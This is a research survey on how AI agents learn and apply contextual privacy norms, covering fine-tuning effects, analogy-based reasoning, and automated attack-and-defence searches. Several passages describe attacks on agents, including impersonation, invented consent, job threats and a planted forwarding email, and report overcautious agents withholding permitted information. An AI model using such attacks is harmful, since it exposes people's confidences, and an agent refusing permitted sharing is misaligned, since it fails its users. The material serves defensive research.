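Companies often fine-tune models for their own purposes, so an agent has to keep its privacy norms through training unrelated to privacy. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that it may lose them. They wrote 3,000 ordinary office requests, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, and paired each with two equally effective replies. In one, the assistant asks before it looks through emails or files, and in the other it uses whatever seems relevant without asking. Neither violates anyone's privacy, because a personal assistant may reasonably do either.

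Goel and colleagues fine-tuned six models on each set of replies and tested them on PrivacyLens questions about what to disclose. The models trained to ask first lost less than 1.5% of their accuracy, while those trained to help without asking lost 70.2% on average. The latter drop is relative, so a model that had answered 90 of 100 questions correctly would now answer about 27 correctly. On a test of whether models withhold information from earlier conversations, the average drop was 15%.

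Existing datasets had a milder effect. The table shows how much PrivacyLens accuracy changed after fine-tuning on them.

| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally supportive conversations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables for debugging | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Training on school math problems caused almost no change. The debugging result is the most surprising because code has no social content. Goel and colleagues suggest that the models learned to treat any available information as fit to show, and then did the same with people's private details.

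A company could easily overlook the problem, because after training on supportive conversations or customer support, the models' scores on a test of harmful behaviour changed by at most 2%, and their general knowledge stayed the same or improved. Simple remedies helped only partly. Removing the most damaging tenth of the supportive conversations reduced GPT-4o mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Replacing half of the "help without asking" replies with "ask first" replies reduced its loss from 98.1% to 65%.

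The study covers only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may behave differently. When the researchers put up to 256 examples of overeager help into the prompt instead of training on them, privacy didn't get measurably worse.

In one sense, this experiment is the clearest evidence that training can teach a privacy norm without a list of rules, although it taught the wrong norm. Without being told to, the models learned from examples to treat available information as free to use, and they extended this to situations far from the office. Training on the novels had the opposite effect, pushing models towards withholding information. Because PrivacyLens contains only violations, either shift can change a model's score even if its understanding of the cases stays the same.

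### Where people's standards enter

None of the four methods uses a list of rules, but each depends on human standards at several points. Sometimes people supply the standard directly, but more often a language model applies it after people have chosen the model and written its instructions. The novels method uses the fewest present-day judgements in training, but people still picked the books, set the weights and tested the result against court cases and surveys. All four studies use PrivacyLens as a test, so mistakes in its labels affect the evidence for all of them.

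| Source of norms | Data | Reward or preference | Judge | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenarios | Researchers chose the domains and three transmission principles; GPT-4 wrote the cases | GPT-4 chose the keywords; researchers balanced required against restricted ones | A keyword search, and GPT-4o for PrivacyLens | GPT-4's held-out scenarios; PrivacyLens, with norms from US law, research and crowdworkers |
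| Preferences among agents' answers | PrivacyLens cases | A language model listed the sensitive items; researchers decided that any leak outweighs helpfulness | Mistral 7B, which earlier researchers had checked against human raters | Held-out PrivacyLens cases; ConfAIde, with survey-based norms |
| Human annotation | Language models wrote the scenarios; 599 people judged the answers | A language model compares answers with people's annotations as a guide | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also read annotations | Held-out scenarios with human annotations; PrivacyLens |
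| Novels | Novelists portrayed the norms; researchers chose the books; a language model extracted the norms | Researchers set the six weights; half the reward depends on the books' norms | Language models, with errors that researchers found by hand | HIPAA court cases, people's ratings in ConfAIde, experts' labels for photo locations, PrivacyLens and Lan's scenarios |

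## How can a norm be extended to a case no one has judged?

Even a well-trained agent will meet information flows that nobody has judged, such as the delivery robot operator's request for a live feed from the seller's door camera. Lawyers and judges have faced this problem with new technologies for more than a century, and they usually reason by analogy.

### Analogy in the law

In 1890, the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy", an article prompted partly by instant photography. Earlier cameras were so slow that people had to sit for a portrait, so a court could rule that a photographer who sold the picture without permission had broken a contract or a trust. Instant cameras let people photograph strangers, with whom they had no contract.

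Warren and Brandeis found their analogy in cases about unpublished letters and works of art. Courts had stopped people from publishing these without the author's consent, usually describing this as protecting property. But the courts also protected letters with no market value. Warren and Brandeis argued that the real purpose was to let people decide how far to share their thoughts and feelings, and that a secret photograph could defeat that purpose too.

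The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents had pointed a thermal imager at a house from the street, looking for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The settled case was a physical search of a home, which normally requires a warrant. That rule keeps the government from learning what happens inside, and the imager let the agents learn some of it without going in. The Court therefore ruled that they had searched the home.

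This kind of reasoning has three steps: find the nearest settled case, state the purpose of its rule, and ask whether the new practice defeats that purpose. People often disagree about which case is nearest. The four dissenting justices in *Kyllo* compared using the thermal imager to a neighbour noticing that snow melts faster on one roof than on others, because in both cases the heat had already left the house.

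In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records without a warrant. Rulings from the 1970s let police get bank records and dialled numbers without one, because customers had given that information to a company. By five votes to four, the Court found that location records were closer to constant tracking of a person's movements than to those business records, and required a warrant.

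### Nissenbaum's decision heuristic

Contextual integrity has a procedure for evaluating new practices, which Nissenbaum calls a decision heuristic. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) explain its nine steps in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*. The table applies them to the door camera. The answers are one plausible reading, and someone else might fill in the later rows differently.

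| Step | Door camera |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the new practice as an information flow | The seller's agent streams live video to the robot's operator |
| 2. Identify the information, activity, purpose and context | Video of the step and the street, to guide a pickup, in second-hand trade between strangers |
| 3. Identify subjects, sender and recipient | The household, neighbours and passers-by; the seller's agent; a company that is neither buyer nor seller |
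| 4. Identify the transmission principle | The operator asks, with no limit on time or recording |
| 5. Find the established norm and the departures from it | A courier sees the doorstep briefly. The feed shows more, for longer, to a company that could keep it |
| 6. Make a first assessment | The flow departs from the norm, so it is presumptively a violation |
| 7. Consider moral and political factors | Neighbours have no say, and the operator could build up records of many homes |
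| 8. Weigh those factors against the purposes of the context | The feed helps the handover, but strangers can trade safely only if they don't have to expose their homes |
| 9. Recommend a course of action | Refuse the open feed; offer a photo of the step, if the seller agrees |

A departure from a norm is only a presumptive violation, because the norm may be worth breaking. Kumar and colleagues give the example of sending health data to public agencies during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the benefit to society could outweigh the concerns. Without the later steps, the theory would always favour existing practice. *When PETs misbehave* (2023), an analysis of privacy-enhancing technologies, calls this a conservative bias.

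A new flow may also have no norm to depart from. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, call this a lacuna, or gap. In their version of the heuristic, the analysis ends if the flow conforms to a norm and continues if there is a breach or a gap. The evaluator then considers the effects on everyone involved, followed by broader principles such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes of the context. Someone who thinks couriers are too different from robots to supply a norm would therefore still have to evaluate the door camera. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) likewise applies a legitimacy test, whether a flow supports the purposes of its context, even when no established norm exists.

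The evaluation takes a lot of evidence. For their worked example on fitness trackers, Kumar and colleagues combined interviews with 54 people, scholarship, and statements from the tracker's manufacturer. They noted that patients already choose to tell doctors about their exercise when it matters for their care. If the tracker sends the data automatically, patients lose the chance to explain it. One interviewee's tracker had recorded changes in air pressure during a hurricane as dozens of flights of stairs. Insurers could also use the data to set prices, which might make care more expensive for people who are already disadvantaged. An agent answering the robot's operator has only moments to respond and probably has no interviews to draw on.

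### Disputes about comparisons and purposes

Prégent (2025) argues in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology* that evaluators can reach opposite verdicts with this heuristic. Nissenbaum compared the web to a library, where librarians keep borrowing records confidential, to judge whether search engines may record what people look up. On that comparison, recording searches departs from the norm. But newspapers and television news are also public sources of information, and their norms favour open access. Prégent argues that recording searches wouldn't seem to depart from those norms, so the analysis would end before anyone considered the moral harms of recording them.

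People can also disagree about the purposes of a context. Nissenbaum describes the values of US health care as relieving suffering, curing illness and promoting health. Prégent replies that someone could look at the country's largely market-based system and conclude that its dominant values are efficiency and the quick sale of new treatments.

Prégent concludes that when a technology disrupts a context's norms and values, the heuristic can assess it only in retrospect, after new ones have settled. This is persuasive for something as disruptive as the early web, but the door camera is a smaller change. Second-hand trade had norms and purposes before delivery robots, and most of them still apply. The argument is also weaker against the version with gaps, where a missing norm leads to evaluation instead of ending the analysis. The evaluator still has to establish what the context is for.

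Describing the flow can also be difficult. Nissenbaum (2019) observes in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that the theory's norms do not apply at all to data with no apparent meaning, such as bare GPS coordinates. If the robot's operator asked for raw distance readings from the camera instead of video, the agent might find no norm for them, even though software could turn them into a record of who came and went.

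### Has anyone automated the heuristic?

In their April 2026 study of novels, Franchi and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, said that implementing the heuristic for flows without established norms was future work. No published system appears to have done this since. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (May 2026) draws on both norm matching and the later evaluation to judge agents' actions, but presents the result as an analytical framework.

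As of October, researchers were still applying the theory by hand. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) uses it to examine AI companies that pass users' conversations to the police. The analysis requires a purpose for the original conversation, and the paper uses "to generate responses" as the baseline. This is reasonable, but some users talk to a chatbot as they would to a friend or a therapist, and a police referral would depart from those relationships in a different way.

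A language model could easily fill in every row of the table, but it is difficult to check whether it has found the right norm in step 5 and the right purposes in step 8. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that people applying the heuristic may need to consult experts.

### Filling in missing context

Some cases seem unprecedented only because the agent lacks a fact. For example, the door camera is much easier to judge if the seller has already agreed to live video during pickups. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) tests how much such facts help. It takes PrivacyLens and ConfAIde cases in which sharing was inappropriate and adds an acceptable counterpart to each, for a total of 986 PrivacyLens cases and 540 ConfAIde cases.

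Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved only 63% to 76% of the acceptable PrivacyLens flows, a weakness that tests containing only violations can't detect. When Yi and colleagues told Gemini to consider privacy norms, its approval rate fell from 69.0% to 40.6%.

As in the HIPAA cases, models also made assumptions when facts were missing. In one case, an insurance agent sends clients' insurance information to a coworker in a Slack direct message. The dataset labels this inappropriate, but Gemini approved it, assuming that the company had standard security protocols. Yi and colleagues read samples of Gemini's explanations and identified nine kinds of assumption, including assumptions about whether the subject had consented, whether the recipient had authorisation, and whether such sharing was standard practice.

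Their framework, Camber, adds context to a case before the model judges it. The table shows Gemini's average F1 scores on the PrivacyLens cases.

| Context added to the case | Neutral question | Question that mentions privacy norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 56 |
| A detail with no bearing on the verdict | 77 | 60 |
| A detail about one of the five parameters that supports the verdict | 89 | 73 |
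| A detail that settles one of the nine kinds of assumption | 91 | 80 |

Relevant details helped a lot and made the wording of the question matter less. But the language model that wrote the details in the last two rows was given the correct verdict and instructions to support it. In a case where the sender shouldn't share an alumnus's graduation year, for example, one added detail was a "do not disclose" mark on the record. The experiment therefore shows that models can use a decisive fact once they have it, not that they can find one. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that Camber has no way to get such details from users.

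An agent also might not know what to ask. Details about any of the nine kinds of assumption corrected about as many errors as details about the assumption the model had mentioned, so a model's explanation of one decision is an unreliable guide to which fact it needs.

### Deriving a decision from past ones

An agent can also apply its user's past decisions to new cases. A past decision entails a new one if the user could not consistently decide the new case differently. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who lets an agent send a bank their full social security number to open an account. That person has in effect approved sending part of the number to the same bank for the same purpose.

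Their system, ARIEL, has a language model build several ladders for each user. One ranks types of information from least to most sensitive, and others rank senders, recipients and transmission principles. When a request arrives, ARIEL looks for past decisions that differ from it in at most one of the five parameters. The language model places the old and new values of that parameter on the ladder, and a fixed rule compares them:

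- If the user approved the old request and new level ≤ old level, count a vote to approve.
- If the user refused the old request and new level ≥ old level, count a vote to refuse.

The majority wins. If there is a tie or no votes, ARIEL asks the user.

Suppose the seller's ladder puts a street name at level 2, a full address at 3, a photo of the house at 4 and live video at 5. The seller once approved sending a buyer the full address for a pickup. If the same buyer asks for only the street name, ARIEL approves, because 2 ≤ 3. If the buyer asks for live video, the earlier approval doesn't determine the answer, because 5 > 3. But if the seller had also refused to send that buyer the photo of the house, ARIEL would refuse the video, because 5 ≥ 4.

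Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys, one about smart-home assistants (500 people) and one about student records (302 people). For each person, they used 60 answers as past decisions and had ARIEL predict 10 others. The table shows GPT-5's F1 score for recognising requests that people found acceptable, and how many requests it decided.

| What GPT-5 used | Smart home: F1 | Smart home: decided | Student records: F1 | Student records: decided |
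|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sense of privacy norms | 27.1 | 5,000 of 5,000 | 62.9 | 3,020 of 3,020 |
| Norms taken from the surveys' results | 58.4 | 5,000 | 51.2 | 3,020 |
| The person's past answers, with the option to abstain | 80.0 | 4,921 | 74.4 | 2,961 |
| ARIEL | 87.4 | 3,810 | 84.8 | 1,603 |

Flemings and colleagues' main result is a 40.6% reduction in error on the student-records survey, where the gap between the F1 score and 100 shrank from 25.6 points to 15.2. But ARIEL left 47% of the survey's requests undecided, while GPT-5 abstained on about 2% when given the past answers without the ladders. On the 1,603 requests that ARIEL did decide, GPT-5 scored 82.0 with the past answers alone, so the ladders and rules added only 2.8 points, and ARIEL's main strength is identifying which requests it shouldn't decide.

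Reasoning by analogy can fail when a model treats different things as equivalent. Flemings and colleagues examined 20 mistakes that Gemini made when it reasoned from past answers without ARIEL, and 14 were of this kind. In one, Gemini assumed that someone who shared contacts with parents and close friends would also share them with housemates. ARIEL has a related weakness. Half of the 20 ARIEL errors they examined came from badly ordered ladders, often because a value such as "housemates" had appeared only once or twice. In another five, the person's own answers contradicted one another.

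ARIEL extends an individual's preferences rather than a norm. It can predict that this seller would refuse live video, but it doesn't determine whether sellers in general should refuse it. It also needs a record of the person's past decisions, and Flemings and colleagues didn't test it on people without one.

### When the agent asks the user

Asking is often the right response to a request like the robot operator's. Unlike a default-deny list, it lets a useful flow go ahead once someone has considered it. But users get tired of frequent questions and may stop paying attention to them. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people often overshare with language models and disagree about what is sensitive. It concludes that agents can't rely on users alone to specify what to withhold.

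The user may also be the wrong person to ask. The door camera films neighbours and passers-by, and the seller's consent doesn't cover them. ARIEL can't represent this problem because it assumes the user is always the subject of the data.

### A harm with no near precedent

Assistants with long-term memory present a harder case than the door camera, which at least resembles a courier's visit. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that learns something while giving health advice and later uses it to write an email to a colleague. The GDPR's limits on reusing data for new purposes address part of this problem.

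Suppose the seller once asked the assistant about an illness that is expensive to treat. Weeks later, the same assistant negotiates the sale of the keyboard and accepts a low first offer because it remembers that the seller needs money soon. The buyer learns nothing about the illness, but the seller has lost money because of what they told the assistant in confidence. Old rules forbid using a confidence for another purpose, but it is less clear how they apply to an assistant that was trying to help the person who confided in it.

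ARIEL wouldn't detect this harm, because it runs only when a third party requests data, and nobody has. Even if the assistant treated its own use of the memory as a request, the recipient and purpose would probably both differ from those in any past decision, so ARIEL would have nothing to compare and would ask the seller. Asking would be good, but the assistant would first have to notice that there was something to ask about.

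More context might not settle the case either. The seller may have agreed that the assistant could use personal information "to help me", which is too vague to settle it. One of Camber's nine assumptions is that sharing follows standard practice, but no standard practice exists yet for this case.

Analogy supports both answers. Few people would object if a husband selling a keyboard for his sick wife took her medical bills into account, but many would object if an insurer used a customer's medical claims to decide what to pay for the customer's old car. The assistant resembles the husband because it acts for the seller, and it resembles the insurer because a company runs it and the seller can't see what it took into account.

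Nissenbaum's heuristic at least lets us state the disagreement clearly. The assistant did its job if second-hand trade exists to move goods quickly, but if it exists so that strangers can agree on a fair price, the seller bargained at a hidden disadvantage. The better argument probably comes from the purposes of health advice, because people will confide less in an assistant if what they tell it can later cost them money. An agent could make that argument too, but it would need evidence from people about what they expect when they ask for health advice.

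## Can agents find privacy risks and write their own safeguards?

Reasoning by analogy requires someone to notice a new case first. Agents might help notice new cases too, because researchers can run thousands of simulated conversations between them and look for leaks. Researchers have found attacks this way that nobody had written down, and models have drafted safeguards that work fairly well. In nearly all of this work, though, people had already decided what counted as private.

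### Attack and defence in turn

Zhang and Yang simulate three agents that act for the data subject, the sender and the recipient. The subject's agent first passes sensitive information to the sender's agent through mock versions of applications such as Gmail and Messenger. The recipient's agent then tries to get it. In one scenario, a book editor's partner has confided in him about problems in their relationship, and his boss's agent tries to find out what she told him.

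A simulation with fixed instructions tests only the approaches its designer thought of, so Zhang and Yang search for better instructions. After each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the transcripts with the worst leaks, along with earlier instructions and their scores, and writes a new instruction for the recipient's agent.

Thirty of these searches run in parallel for ten steps. At each step, every search tests its instruction in one simulation, and the most successful instruction gets ten more to check that it wasn't just lucky. This adds up to 400 simulations per scenario. If a step's winning instruction beats all earlier ones, the best transcripts go to all 30 searches so each can build on them. Sharing transcripts at every step worked less well because the searches converged on the same idea.

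The score, called leak velocity, measures whether sensitive items leak and how soon. It is 1 if the sender's agent reveals every item in its first action, lower if the items come out later, and 0 if none do. In the editor's scenario, the best instruction scored 0.07 at the first search step and 0.96 at the eighth, as the instructions moved from appeals to loyalty towards threats to the editor's job. Leak velocity gives the search more guidance than a plain leak rate, but an average of 42% could mean quick leaks in some runs or slow leaks in most.

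A second search then rewrites the sender's instruction to find one defence that works in all five training scenarios. The two searches take turns. The table shows the average leak velocity after each turn, with GPT-4.1 mini running all the agents.

| Attack | Defence | Five training scenarios | 100 other norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General instruction to protect privacy | 3.4% | 31.2% |
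| False urgency and invented consent | The same instruction | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| The same attacks | Confirm consent with the subject | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Impersonating the subject | The same consent check | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| The same attacks | Verify the sender's identity at each step | 7.1% | 2.9% |

The training scenarios start lower because Zhang and Yang chose ones that hardly leaked at first. After the identity check, they struggled to find a more effective attack.

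The recipient's agent wrote from its own account and claimed to be the data subject. Zhang and Yang think this impersonation would never fool a person, but the previous defence made the sender's agent look for consent without checking who was giving it. A model also wrote a thorough defensive instruction without any search. This instruction held leak velocity to 1.4% against direct requests, but a new attack search raised it to 46.3%.

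The defences applied to the 100 other norms without changes, but Gemini had to adapt the attacks to each scenario. Giving Gemini information about which adapted attacks had worked best raised impersonation's score against the consent check from 17.6% to 32.4%. The identity check reduced that score to 4.9%.

Zhang and Yang also tried impersonation on a newer model, GPT-5.1, which operated a live Outlook account through OpenAI's Atlas browser. The attack extracted a mental-health diagnosis in 3 of 5 trials. The weakness therefore isn't limited to the mock applications, but five trials are too few to estimate how common it is.

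The identity check made the sender's agent less helpful. When the recipient's agent only made small talk, the share of helpful actions by the sender's agent fell from 93.4% to 31.2%. Zhang and Yang fixed this by adding a sentence that told the agent to deal promptly and helpfully with messages unrelated to sensitive information. Helpful actions rose to 96.2%, and leak velocity under attack was 5.2%. The search did not select for helpfulness because its score counted only leaks. It also did not need to produce rules for when sharing is right. The subject's agent switches off after handing over the information, so nobody can give real consent and a refusal is always correct.

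### New routes to known violations

Zhang and Yang present their method as a way of surfacing "previously unrealized vulnerabilities", and it does find unfamiliar attacks, but each successful attack is a new route to a violation that people had already defined. Every scenario starts from a PrivacyLens norm that specifies the type of information that mustn't reach the recipient. A language model filled in the specific secrets, and the researchers edited them before the search began. During the search, a language model checks each action of the sender's agent for those secrets. This task is simple enough that the model agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of 200 actions.

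New routes matter, because a company that deploys agents would want to know that they accept forged consent. A new violation, however, would be an information flow that no existing norm covers but that people would object to once they understood it. This search cannot recognise one, because any flow that reveals none of the listed secrets scores 0.

If the editor's agent tells his boss, "I'll have to ask my partner before I share what she said about our relationship," the boss learns that she said something worth hiding. The reply would probably still count as a success for the defence, because it contains none of the listed confidences. A consent check could make such replies more common.

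*AgentCIScope* (2026), the benchmark on which Guo and colleagues tested 12 agents, is similarly limited because its tests are built from cases that someone had already identified as privacy problems. An automated pipeline turns these seed cases into working tests, each with an explicit "privacy contract", and produces many more situations than people could write by hand.

### Models that write the safeguards

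Other projects have models write rules, policies or advice for agents. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to distil rules from simulated conversations. Conseca, from *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), has a model write a new policy for every task. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to advise an agent while it works. 1-2-3 Check, which splits the work of summarising a meeting among three agents, mostly applies safeguards rather than writing them.

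| System | What models produce | What people fixed beforehand | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Rules on what to share, blur or block, and a fixed format for incoming messages | Which example conversations were legitimate and which were attacks | Successful privacy attacks on GPT-5 fell from 84.7% to 10.2% |
| Conseca | A policy for each task, with reasons | Which information the policy writer may trust, and some sample policies | The agent completed 12 of 20 tasks, against 14 with no policy |
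| Contextualized Privacy Defense | Advice before the agent's next action | Which items the agent may share, which it must withhold, and the reward | In new scenarios, the agent withheld 94.2% of protected items and shared 80.6% of permitted ones |
| 1-2-3 Check | A list of events, a private or public label for each, and a summary | The checking agent's privacy rules for each field | GPT-4o summaries that leaked a secret or omitted public information fell from 26.3% to 17.5% |

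These results come from different tests, so the percentages don't rank the systems.

### Rules from example conversations

Firewalls comes closest to inferring a norm from evidence. In its tests, a user's assistant arranges travel, housing or insurance with a company's agent, which may try to extract more information than it needs. Claude Sonnet 4 read logs of legitimate and hostile conversations for two fictional users in each field, and revised its rules after each one. The travel rules are 109 lines long. For example, they let the assistant give the user's budget as a range and age as "adult", but stop it from sharing the user's spending history.

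A separate model applies these rules to the user's data before the assistant sees it. This model never receives the company's messages, so the company can't use them to get an exception. A second firewall turns each incoming message into fixed fields, such as price and room type, much as Maris makes agents fill in forms. This removes persuasive language because it doesn't fit any of the fields.

The learned rules vary with context, so the assistant may mention an allergy when it books a trip but not when it looks for a flat. The rules also protected people whose conversations Claude hadn't read. In the travel tests with GPT-5, 9.1% of privacy attacks on those people succeeded, compared with 6.4% of attacks on people whose conversations Claude had read.

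When Claude wrote rules from only a quarter of the original conversations, none of 12 privacy attacks succeeded, compared with about 83% without a firewall. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a few examples are enough to learn a field's norms. But Claude may already have known most of these norms, and the conversations may mainly have prompted it to write them down. The privacy rules also provided only part of the protection. In the travel tests, the rules alone cut the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 88.5% to 29.3%, while the message converter alone cut it to 20.7%.

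Claude also had a large hint, because it knew which of the example conversations were attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues deliberately included both legitimate conversations and attacks, because they expected legitimate ones alone to produce rules that were too loose and attacks alone to produce rules that were too strict. But to label a conversation an attack, someone must already have judged that the company's agent was asking for too much, so Claude was describing a boundary that had already been set.

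Most of the remaining privacy failures concerned how much detail the assistant disclosed. In one, it disclosed "rock climbing and scuba diving" where the benchmark's expected answer was "high-risk adventure activities". A travel insurer might have good reasons to ask which sports a customer does, so whether this counts as a failure depends on the benchmark's standard for appropriate detail.

Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that real logs record what users and assistants did, which may differ from what users would endorse on reflection. If people routinely overshare with travel agents, a model could learn oversharing as the norm. The researchers recommend treating logs as noisy evidence and having people review the rules.

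### A policy for each task

Conseca relies less on human judgements about particular information flows. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the user's request, the documentation for the agent's tools, and background information that the developer trusts, such as a list of email addresses. It then writes a policy that allows or forbids each type of action and gives a reason. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed the agent to send messages to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbade it to delete anything. An ordinary program enforces the policy, so instructions in a malicious email can't override it.

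Tsai and Bagdasarian tested this by planting an email that asked for all messages about urgent security flaws to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion let the agent complete about as many tasks as Conseca did, but didn't stop the inappropriate forwarding.

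Gemini has to write the policy without reading the emails, because an attacker may have written some of them. This limits what the policy can protect. When Emma asks her assistant to report her sick, Conseca could restrict the message to her manager's address. But Gemini wouldn't have read the emails in her inbox that mention IVF, so it would have no reason to name that topic in the policy.

Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of social norms and the user's preferences. Their experiment hardly tests that understanding, since it uses 20 invented tasks and one planted email, and it measures security more than privacy. Their system therefore offers the least evidence that the model judges well what is appropriate, even though it gives the model the most freedom to do so.

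### Advice learned from failures

In Contextualized Privacy Defense, a model with 4 billion parameters processes what the agent has just received and generates guidance for its next step, such as declining a request for someone's credit score. To train this guidance model, Wen and colleagues attacked it with a version of Zhang and Yang's search and collected the conversations in which the agent leaked something. They cut each conversation off just before the guidance that had failed. The model then generated new guidance, the agent took one more action, and the researchers rewarded the model based on what the agent disclosed.

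In scenarios outside the training set, the agent withheld 70.0% of protected items before this training and 94.2% afterwards, and it shared about as many permitted items as before. The advice also protected better against new attacks than the alternatives did. When a new search for attacks targeted the trained adviser, the share of protected items that the agent withheld fell from 89.7% to 79.5%. With a fixed instruction that a model had improved by studying failures, that share fell from 89.0% to 55.1%.

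People's values enter through the reward:

reward = 2s / (s + u + S)

Here s is the number of permitted items the agent shares, u is the number of protected items it leaks, and S is the number of permitted items it could have shared. Suppose there are two permitted and two protected items. An agent that shares only the permitted items scores 4/4 = 1, one that discloses all four scores 4/6, about 0.67, and one that discloses nothing scores 0. This formula scores silence below a complete leak, whereas PrivAct's reward made any leak outweigh helpfulness.

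Wen and colleagues rewarded disclosure because an adviser trained on privacy alone made the agent so cautious that it shared only 48.0% of permitted items in new scenarios. They trained the final version on privacy first, then switched to the formula. Someone other than the adviser still had to decide how many leaks to accept in exchange for a useful answer.

The labels also came from outside the adviser. The protected items came from PrivacyLens, GPT-5 invented the permitted ones, and the researchers checked each scenario by hand. When Wen and colleagues asked four models directly which items could be shared, their answers matched 97% to 99% of the labels. So the cases were clear, and the adviser mostly learned to keep applying a familiar norm under pressure. Wen and colleagues think the training reinforced knowledge the model already had.

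1-2-3 Check also tests how well agents apply privacy norms. With GPT-4o, the best arrangement of three agents leaked a secret in 8.5% of summaries and omitted public information in 10.0%. A single GPT-4o working through the same steps leaked a secret in 2.0% of summaries but omitted public information in 32.5%. Dividing the work helped the system include information it was allowed to share, but didn't teach it anything new about what was secret.

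### What a search for norms would need

The search looks for attacks that score high on leak velocity, so more computing power or a better model would produce more attacks on the same list of secrets.

Some improvements would widen the search but still depend on a list of secrets. According to *Agents That Know Too Much*, every benchmark it surveys tests a single place where data can leak, such as a database or the agent's memory, and the field needs one that covers them all under one stated policy. A search on such a benchmark could score what a recipient can work out from a whole session. It might reveal that a count of matching patients can give away a diagnosis, as in the Maris hospital, but only if the diagnosis were already on the list.

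The search would also need to select for variety. When Zhang and Yang repeated the second round from the same starting point, impersonation was again the core tactic. This is good evidence that the weakness is real, but a search that keeps returning to the most effective attack is poorly suited to finding unfamiliar harms.

A search for new violations could vary the situation instead of the attacker's wording, and score the effects on the people involved. When the seller's assistant remembers an expensive illness and accepts a low offer for the keyboard, nothing leaks, so leak velocity would be 0 in every run. But a simulation could run the negotiation many times with and without the illness in the assistant's memory. If the average price were $15 lower with the memory, the health information would have cost the seller money, a harm nobody had listed. The search could then look for other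 tasks in which a remembered fact changes the outcome.

Many of those changes would be welcome. For example, the same comparison would flag an assistant that books a step-free hotel room because it remembers that the user uses a wheelchair. A language model could try to sort the harmful effects from the helpful ones. Wen and colleagues' four models agreed closely on clear cases, but that doesn't show that models would judge unsettled cases correctly. The search could more plausibly give people a short list of surprising effects to consider, which none of these projects has tried.

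## What privacy norms form when agents learn from each other?

Researchers call it norm emergence when agents form a shared rule by interacting with each other. In PrivAct, by contrast, three agents trained together towards a reward that researchers had designed. In experiments, groups of agents converge easily on shared behaviour, but there is much less evidence that the people affected would accept it. Agents tend to copy what they see, and objections and explanations correct this only if someone is there to make them.

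### Norms from excuses

Some of this work predates today's language models. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context*, simulated simple programs that each decide whether their owner's phone should ring. The owner may be at home, at a party, in a meeting, in a library or in an emergency room. Privacy here mostly means being left alone, since a ringing phone can disturb everyone nearby.

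The norms can conflict. In a meeting the norm is to ignore calls, but the norm for family is to answer them. If an agent lets a relative's call through, the people nearby may sanction it, which means reacting in a way that rewards or punishes the choice. In the researchers' system, Poros, the agent also gives its reason. One call goes like this:

1. The agent uses its record of past calls to predict which action will give the best total payoff for its owner, the caller and the neighbours.
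2. It tells the neighbours who is calling and how urgent the call is, and tells the caller where its owner is.
3. Each neighbour's agent works out what it would have done in that situation, and approves or disapproves accordingly.
4. The agents record the episode and use it next time.

Over many calls, the norm "ignore calls in meetings" can become "ignore calls in meetings unless they're urgent". Ajmeri and colleagues ran societies of 250 and 1,000 agents and measured cohesion, the proportion of agents that saw others' actions as complying with the norms. Cohesion was about 52% when agents followed fixed norms, 61% to 64% when they learned from sanctions alone, and 82% to 83% when they also exchanged reasons.

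The researchers set the starting norms and all the payoffs by hand, and the payoffs favour Poros. Suppose an urgent family call comes during a meeting with one other person present. If the owner answers, the owner and the caller each gain 1. In the societies without explanations, the neighbour loses 1, so the total is 1. In Poros, a neighbour who would also have answered gains 1 instead, so the total is 3. Some of the rise in average payoff, from about 1.2 to 2.2, therefore comes from a change in the scoring.

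High cohesion also doesn't mean that the norm is good. When the agents gave a very large weight to their own payoffs, they tended to answer every call, and cohesion was still 82%. They agreed with one another because they would all have done the same thing.

Giving reasons can also violate privacy. If someone in a meeting explains that a caller is their sick father, they disclose his health to their colleagues. Poros agents always explain themselves, and Ajmeri and colleagues left selective explanation to future work. They also suggest that agents might tell white lies, such as saying that a son is in hospital when he is in drug rehabilitation.

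### Norms from past decisions

In *Emergent Privacy Norms for Collaborative Systems*, Ulusoy and Yolum (2019) studied content that concerns several people, such as a group photo. The people in the photo could vote on whether to post it, but voting on every photo is tedious. Their system looks for norms in earlier decisions so that it can skip most of the votes.

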